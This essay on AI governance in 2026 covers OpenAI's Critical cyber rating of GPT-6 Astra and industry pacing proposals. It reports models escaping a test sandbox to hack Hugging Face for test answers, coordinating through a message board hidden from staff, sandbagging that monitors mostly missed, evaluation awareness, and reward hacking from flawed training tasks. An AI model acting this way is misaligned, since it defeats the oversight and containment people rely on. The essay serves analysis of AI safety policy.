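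The campaign's organisers cite several events as signs of progress. One is a dispute over a $200 million contract between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. By the campaign's account, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to uphold the same limits.

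These are use lines, and they resemble two of the campaign's examples. Anthropic's surveillance restriction is narrower, because it covers only domestic surveillance and the campaign's example has no such limit. Nothing in the campaign's account suggests that the call caused the dispute. The campaign does not report that Anthropic cited the call when it refused, or that it adopted the restrictions because of the call. The restrictions were already in the contract, and the company declined to give them up. One of its executives had signed the call, but its chief executive had not. The employees were asking their companies to match Anthropic.

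This case supports the organisers' argument more than it shows their influence. A company can keep its limits when a powerful customer objects, but the customer can then look for a supplier without them. Here the customer was the government, so an international rule would remove that option if the customer itself accepted the rule.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. In a passage about developments since the launch, the organisers list Pope Francis among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, but he died in April 2025, five months before the launch. They also note that the 2026 International AI Safety Report recognised red lines as an emerging idea in governance. Bengio, who chairs that report, and Sören Mindermann, its scientific lead, both signed the call. Their views carry weight, but they are not independent confirmation.

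The campaign's effect on diplomats is harder to judge. The organisers list representatives of the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark as workshop participants. Four of those eight signed the Nordic text at its launch (the EU through the Commission's president). The campaign might have influenced them, but governments that send people to workshops on AI safety are more likely to sign such a text anyway. Finland and Norway, which wrote the text, are not on the organisers' list. The text mentions AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems, so the Hugging Face incident explains its timing better than a campaign launched a year earlier does.

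Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. The increase mostly reflects changes in AI itself. The call's clearest effects were on institutions closer to civil society, such as the UNESCO network that now has a subgroup on red lines. The call may also have made it more normal for officials such as Türk to use the phrase "red lines", although scientists had been using it since the Beijing meeting.

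### What governments had agreed by December 2026

In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, there was no international agreement on AI red lines. The strongest texts of the autumn were nonbinding political statements. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is binding, but it opened for signature a year before the campaign began and does not ban particular technologies.

Among the campaign's ten examples, autonomous weapons have been the subject of formal UN talks for years, and governments extended those talks to 2028 shortly before the Bridgetown summit. The American and Chinese presidents had already endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in 2024. In March 2026, the chemical weapons treaty organisation that Üzümcü once led began a list of possible misuses of AI, and that list could one day support a prohibition.

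The G20 leaders' summit, one of the meetings that the experts in London had identified as an opportunity, was still to come. The United States was due to host it in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

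## OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold and the release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, while governments were still discussing thresholds, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The company released Astra two days later.

### What the framework required

Under the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

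- With no help from a person, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" that work against many well-protected critical systems.
- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a general goal.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. An exploit is a working method for taking advantage of a flaw, and a hardened system has extra protections against attack.

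OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The framework did not describe a Critical standard, and its appendix gives detailed examples of safeguards only for models at the lower level, High. The planned revision of the framework was still to come in mid-August, and OpenAI rated Astra using the 2025 definition word for word. OpenAI therefore had to work out the standard when it already had the model.

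OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that the company's models had improved from 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 to 76% that November. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, about seven months before it rated Astra Critical.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. Astra was not part of the test. To measure the most the models could do, the company had made them less likely to refuse and had left its usual safeguards off.

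The models got out of their isolated test environment onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to get the answers to the test. They also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's own team separately noticed the unusual activity. OpenAI described its part in the incident on 21 July and published its findings on 26 August. It asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to assess the models' behaviour.

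Without being told to, the models planned and carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a real company, to reach a narrow goal. This seems to fit the second condition for Critical, although that depends on whether Hugging Face counts as a hardened target. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, and Astra was the first model it designated Critical. The prototype, or the two models together, had arguably crossed the threshold weeks earlier without anyone declaring it.

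*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents had worked together for months before the break-in, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that keeping close track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the work it considered riskiest.

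Meta had a similar problem. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a 10 August news report on Lieu's congressional website, mentions a Meta model that had hacked an outside system during testing. By then, lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

### A partial pause

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay in Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

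Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the paused work in more detail. Much of it was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the 1 September post that announced the Critical rating, described which work had restarted.

| Work | When it stopped | When it resumed |
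|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which leading models could execute code or use internet tools | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | A limited version "fairly quickly", and the rest case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After the incident | After two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | From 7 August | As each project complied, with "a significant number" still paused on 18 August |
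| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | On hold by 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | On hold by 1 September | After 1 September |

Smaller-scale training and testing continued throughout August, as did other research and product work. Even so, Forlini writes that OpenAI had never paused any part of AI development over safety before. According to Axios, this may have been the first time any leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

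The two-week training pause that headlines focused on is weak evidence that the threshold worked. OpenAI wrote that it paused this training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to secure its systems, so the pause probably began before anyone concluded that Astra might be Critical. The company also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", which is hard to reconcile with its post.

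The threshold's own effect is clearer in the changes OpenAI made on 7 August. It stopped Astra work that broke the new rules and extended its monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools.

### The tests behind the rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several hacking tests. Irregular, an outside security company, ran the first two tests in the table.

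| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Working out how a program functions without its source code, in four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Exploiting flaws in software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in Astra's training data, so it built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after that data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws. On ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face incident, Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches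 GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

Astra's performance on known flaws is weak evidence of whether it met the Critical definition, which concerns unknown ones. The most relevant evidence came from two long tests in OpenAI's laboratory. Experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard tools, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. In the first test, Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the normal protections, so they had Astra attack the official release, which it broke into after another 12 hours. In the second test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

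One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have reasonably argued that Astra was still at High, which would have been cheaper. It chose the stricter rating, which counts in its favour, although a company also benefits from telling customers that its new model is the most powerful yet.

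### Safeguards

OpenAI added protections against two dangers: people who misuse Astra, and Astra itself taking harmful actions that nobody asked for.

- **Isolation:** OpenAI separated risky research work from the internet and from its other networks, so that a single break-in should not be enough to get out.
- **Model security:** It encrypted saved copies of Astra and restricted who could reach them.
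- **Monitoring:** Automated monitors examine Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor picking up something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
- **Internal release:** Astra models must pass alignment tests before employees can use them, and then go through a period of restricted use.
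- **Refusals:** Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a more cautious version.
- **Access:** At release OpenAI blocked ordinary users from advanced work such as creating exploits. It planned to open more of this to vetted defenders in stages.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. It acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitors for customers' use intervene, because they run alongside Astra instead of approving each step. For some customers who use its API, the company cannot link separate requests or pause a task automatically.

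### Who decided that the safeguards were enough

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised that the launch safeguards were sufficient, and the company's leadership agreed. They relied on an internal report, and only a summary of it is public. Under the framework, "leadership" means the chief executive or someone he designates. Leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without consulting them, though the board can reverse those decisions.

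That August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed catastrophic risks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety.

Four private firms tested Astra's defences by trying to jailbreak it. They had more information about those defences than an ordinary user would have, and found nothing serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. However, OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and the company then worked to block those jailbreaks.

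The most useful outside test came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which simulated a difficult hacking exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, much as a future Hugging Face incident might begin. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In a similar test by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a forbidden system 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. Astra had clearly improved on Sol, but its good behaviour in OpenAI's test did not fully carry over to the Institute's.

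The institute could not say how Astra would behave outside a simulation, because the model's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was fake. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had the same problem, and it had only three days for testing. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long the model was set to think. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

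None of these evaluators ruled on whether the safeguards were adequate overall, and none could have delayed the release. Under the framework, their findings are advice to the people at OpenAI who decide.

### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary published on the day of release, reported that Astra's monitorability had fallen, meaning that people and automated monitors were less able than before to tell from its reasoning what it was doing. Astra writes shorter chains of thought and has much more control over what they contain. The AI Security Institute found that Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning.

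In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to get questions about dangerous knowledge wrong on purpose and to hide this. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, though it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Astra did this because researchers told it to, and in several of the sabotage tests, monitors that also saw its actions caught almost everything. But the Berkeley researchers found no reliable way to detect this kind of sandbagging, which can make a capability rating too low. The cyber rating is probably not too low, since Astra reached the top level. Its other ratings are less certain. OpenAI placed Astra below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement because its scores fell short of those levels, but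 a model hiding its ability would produce the same scores.

OpenAI writes that it will not accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. This limit is in effect another threshold, and the company has not said what it is.

### Did the threshold hold?

The threshold was a conditional limit, and OpenAI did much of what it had promised to do if a model reached it. The company tested its model, published an unwelcome result, stopped the work that did not meet its new rules and spent heavily on safeguards. It then released Astra with the most dangerous abilities restricted. Sam Altman wrote on 18 August that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety, and it did. OpenAI never promised in its framework to keep a Critical model off the market, so releasing one did not in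 itself break the promise.

The framework calls for OpenAI to "halt further development", but OpenAI halted only part of its development. OpenAI could reply that the halt lasts only until it has specified the right standards, and that the work it allowed to continue met them. But it listed its stricter controls in the same 7 August post that announced the problem. If such a list is enough to end a halt, a halt can end on the day it begins.

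The clause about halting never formally applied, because OpenAI never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it formally rated Astra Critical. When it announced the rating, it said in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

OpenAI was sensible to act before the formal rating rather than wait for certainty. But only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release, so this doesn't show whether OpenAI would have held Astra back for a year if the safeguards had taken that long while competitors released models.

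The framework also has no level above Critical, although Koessler and colleagues had suggested an upper tier for which no safeguard would be enough. However capable a model becomes, OpenAI can release it once the company's leadership is satisfied with the protections. Such a threshold can make a release slower, more expensive and probably safer, but it cannot rule one out.

### The same model under the Beijing line

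The Beijing scientists drew a line against autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses, and they made no exception for systems with good safeguards. OpenAI describes Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Its safeguards are meant to prevent disasters such as an intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. Astra therefore probably crosses the Beijing line, although OpenAI's framework allows the company to sell it.

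There is little sign that the Beijing statement, or any other declaration by scientists, affected what OpenAI did that summer. OpenAI published its first framework three months before the Beijing meeting, and in its posts about Astra it credits the framework and the Hugging Face incident. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's talk of "pacing" echoed a public letter safety experts signed after the hack. One shared word is weak evidence of influence, and OpenAI had stopped some research runs immediately after the incident, probably before the letter was written.

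This case does not prove that declarations are useless. Warnings from scientists may have influenced the people who wrote the framework in 2023, and OpenAI's actions three years later cannot show whether that happened. OpenAI also already had a written threshold, so the case does not show how a declaration might affect a developer without one.

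## Proposals for shared limits in autumn 2026

When OpenAI released Astra, it had decided for itself what its Critical threshold required, and the threshold did not apply to its competitors. Between September and December 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic asked for limits that would apply to every leading developer. By then the companies' leaders broadly agreed that AI was advancing too fast, but they disagreed about what to measure, and nobody said where the first limit should be.

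### "Pace the frontier"

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that the industry should slow down because models could improve faster than researchers learned to understand and control them. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, joined the call that day. Of the four, only Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter. Altman also supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

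Pacing is milder than pausing, but Amodei wrote that democracies can still slow down only by as much as American companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because a longer slowdown would let those projects pull ahead. He therefore wanted to keep the lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that a larger lead is always better.

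This is a serious weakness in the plan, because anyone who opposes a slowdown can always say that the lead is still too small. Also, one way to widen the lead is to develop American AI faster, which defeats the purpose of a slowdown. But Amodei's worry about China is reasonable, and export controls can widen the lead without speeding up anyone's AI development.

Six days after the essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to a slowdown that would hold back improvements to their products. Whatever the merits of the case, competitors who privately coordinate a slowdown run a legal risk that they would not face if a law required it. OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models on 22 September, four days after the suit, and Infobae presents the releases as a response to it. Four days is very little time to prepare a model, so the timing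 may well be a coincidence.

On 13 October about 400 scientists published a letter on containing models capable of serious cyberattacks. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who has long doubted that AI threatens humanity, dissented. Containment is a more modest aim than pacing, because a developer could in principle keep building stronger models as long as it kept them securely contained. It also had the most recent evidence behind it, since OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer.

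### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

OpenAI had another containment failure on 20 September. During training, an internal model connected to the internet through a fault in the network filters. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models and started training again 11 days later. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

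The escape is enough to explain the pause, although the pause began eight days after Altman endorsed Amodei's essay. OpenAI had reacted similarly to the Hugging Face incident, before the essay existed.

Anthropic's slowdown is a better example of pacing by choice, because no incident preceded it. The company postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

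Outsiders cannot easily check whether the run would otherwise have started in November. Anthropic also chose the length of the delay, and six weeks is about a quarter of the pause the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. Still, Anthropic delayed its main training run voluntarily, which is a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement. Both companies continued other work. According to The Tribune, The Washington Post noted that they kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown.

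### A score for predicting text

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote two essays that autumn. In September he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if it had to, but that this would not be enough. He wanted widely mandated safety requirements, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

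On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that developers compare their models' progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and agree on limits based partly on that measure.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Perplexity depends on how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually followed. Suppose three successive words are one token each, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

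1. Multiply the probabilities: 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64.
2. Take the cube root, because there are three words: 1/4.
3. Divide 1 by the result: 1 ÷ 1/4 = 4.

A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1.

OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number, which researchers also call pretraining loss. In the example the loss is about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. The perplexities in the table are correct only if OpenAI also uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

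| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", which he cannot name |

The small differences compound with every token. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the actual text about ten billion times as much probability as a model at 0.99 does (e²³ ≈ 10¹⁰).

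### Why Pachocki chose perplexity

Ordinary benchmarks become too easy as models improve. A test that was hard for GPT-3 was easy for GPT-4, so a limit set as a score on that test would soon have become meaningless. Perplexity has stayed informative since GPT-2, and Pachocki expects that to continue.

Pachocki also wanted a measure that works no matter who does the research, and a limit on perplexity would apply to improvements found by either people or AI. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a new model suddenly began to solve them one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027, with AI finding simple improvements that people had missed for years.

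A compute threshold would miss them, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. That is below the threshold California, New York and Illinois use to identify frontier models. Pachocki is right that lawmakers need a better measure than compute.

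A different drawback of perplexity is that nobody knows what a model with a given score will be able to do until one reaches it. Pachocki admits that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which level. A capability threshold specifies the danger, whereas a perplexity limit of 0.70 would be a guess that dangerous abilities may appear below that score.

He also expects perplexity to approach a floor, because some text is impossible to predict. Nobody knows where that floor is, but small improvements in the score near it would correspond to large gains in ability. A series of limits set at equal intervals of perplexity would therefore allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

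### Comparing scores between companies

OpenAI's figures measure how well its models predict the company's own internal code, so no competitor can repeat the measurement without that code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief similarly complained that different labs' scores are not directly comparable.

Even a common set of texts would not make perplexity scores comparable, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1/4. The first treats the word as one token and scores a perplexity of 4. The second splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1/2 and scores 2. The second appears much better, although both predict the word equally well. Calculating perplexity per character instead of per token would remove this distortion.

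Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, think a reasonable third party could easily assemble a shared dataset. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, they worry more about cheating. For example, a developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Because the model gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, and it would pass any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones and would struggle to tell whether a new training objective was an honest improvement or an evasion.

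### The milestone that would lift the first limit

Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross the first limit until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. In one experiment, the existing monitors had missed most of Astra's deliberate errors.

Lower perplexity tends to make models harder to monitor, which is a good reason to tie a perplexity limit to monitorability. Better pretraining lowers perplexity and lets a model solve more problems without writing anything down, whereas when reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason at length, much of the reasoning appears in text that a monitor can read.

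But "the development of a successor" is not yet a test, because a company could develop a new monitor that works badly. In September Pachocki had mentioned tools that examine a model's internal activity along with its written reasoning. A usable milestone would state how well such a tool must perform. For example, it might have to catch 99% of deliberate errors in an experiment like the one with Astra, including errors by models that outsiders had trained to hide them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

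The essay also gives no number for the first limit and no start date, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an obvious candidate, because Pachocki expects new abilities there and wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them.

### Altman and Brockman's proposal

Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the idea in more general terms in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes their two principles: the limits can rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer must demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.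 Altman and Brockman recommend perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for the thresholds, and monitorability as the main criterion for passing the first one.

One of their reasons goes further than Pachocki's. They write that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became too much smarter than them. Good safety research alone would therefore not remove their reason for a limit, which is an unusual position for a developer. They add that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

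It is still a conditional limit, but much weaker than the prohibition the Future of Life Institute proposed in October 2025, which would be lifted only with scientific consensus and public support. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't say how society would decide or what happens in the meantime.

They also leave out who would check that developers kept to the limits and what would happen to any that broke them. OpenAI's leaders had earlier been more specific. In May 2023, Altman and Brockman suggested an agreed annual cap on the growth of the most powerful AI and an international agency like the one for nuclear energy, according to Infobae. Pachocki had named three possible enforcers as recently as September. Altman called the November proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, so the omissions may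 be temporary.

They argue for a common standard so that careful developers do not lose business to careless ones, and the September pause gives them a real example. But Stanciuc reports that Altman also said at a conference that autumn that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had a clause on competitors that allowed this, and OpenAI could remove it without anyone else's agreement.

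### Amodei's proposal for a law

About five hours before Altman and Brockman's post, Amodei published a second essay, this time with principles for legislation. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced systems. It would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build the next one.

The waiting period is the most concrete figure in the companies' proposals. It is easier to define than a level of intelligence because it runs from a known date, but an inspector would need access to a company's internal systems to check whether engineers had used the model early. A waiting period would directly slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on its successor. It would also give testers time with the model. Apollo Research had only three days with Astra.

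Amodei presented his five main principles as a minimum and opposed broad preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate and objects that the company encourages rivals to copy its safety practices while also encouraging them to race towards superintelligence. A law would answer part of this objection because it would also bind Anthropic, but only if the waiting period were long enough for someone to find a problem and act on it.

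### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that the aim should be to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better successors) without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

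Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a considerably more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 at almost the same loss.

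There is historical evidence for Kaplan's view. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If the Future of Life Institute had defined "more powerful than GPT-4" by perplexity, its proposed pause would not have covered most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

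Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that he thinks this would cost almost nothing, which would make the limit easy to evade.

He also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. A flawed training task can reward a model for cheating. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that defects in some of them contributed to recent incidents. Its larger models also do better on an automated test of misalignment. The large Fable 5.2 scored 2.67 and the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, where lower is better.

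Those scores are weak evidence because, as Kaplan warns, models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the trend. He also accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down. Both ways of making a model more capable therefore have a drawback, since reinforcement learning can teach it to pursue the wrong thing and better pretraining makes it harder to see what it is pursuing. To deal with the hidden reasoning, Kaplan proposes making monitors more capable along with the models, so that the monitors can still catch specific misconduct such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation. Pachocki expects monitoring to improve too slowly for this to work.

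### Answers to Kaplan

Pachocki had already conceded the first objection when he listed progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his measure. The objection defeats a limit based on perplexity alone, but he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements".

Larsen and colleagues, who wrote two days before Kaplan, had also considered most of his points. They think further training could plausibly turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the cap. They would still support the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They argue that an incomplete standard can be extended, and that auditors would probably catch the worst cheating.

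Their main worry, which Kaplan's three objections do not cover, is that unused training methods will accumulate if developers are allowed to look for better ones but not to use them. When the limit lifts, or if a thief or defector obtains the methods, capability could jump within months to nearly the level it would have reached without the limit. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods as well. They add that almost every way of slowing AI creates a similar backlog, and that the extra time could still be worth it.

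Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests stationing outside auditors inside the companies and requiring a delay before developers use a new model internally to build its successor. The delay fits Amodei's waiting period. Kaplan's measurements are better than perplexity alone, but they make agreement harder because each extra measure gives the companies something else to dispute.

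Companies had rarely shared their loss figures before Pachocki's essay. Kaplan published Anthropic's twelve days after it, and writes that he did so because OpenAI had published its own. No limit followed, but outsiders can now check some of both companies' claims about the pace of progress.

### The two texts that companies signed

None of these proposals had become an agreement by early December. Companies had signed two other texts, and both were more modest.

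The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. It covers all AI, which the administration calls "Super Intelligence." Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month after that deadline.

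The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

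| Text | What it asks for | Number or date | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki, 22 November | Limits on perplexity and other measures until monitoring improves | None | Not specified |
| Amodei, 30 November | A law on risk assessment, testing and oversight, with a wait before a new model helps build the next | Perhaps 60 to 90 days for the wait | Independent testers |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Limits on how far AI exceeds people, which rise as safeguards improve | None | Not specified |
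| White House accord, 29 September | Safety teams, outside auditors and minimum standards for internal controls | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Auditors hired by the companies |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared incident alerts | None | Outside testers, in some cases |

The accord has the firmest dates, and its list of companies includes most of the leading American developers. But neither signed text sets a level of capability or risk at which a developer must stop. An auditor under the accord could find that a company's controls work as designed even while the company trains a model that nobody can monitor. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that misses a date risks little more than embarrassment and the White House's displeasure.

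The two sets of ideas could still converge. According to thezvi, Altman wrote that the companies had agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices, and that a discussion about perplexity could help. The standards due in January are the next opportunity to turn a proposed limit into a commitment with a date.

### Pachocki and the Global Call

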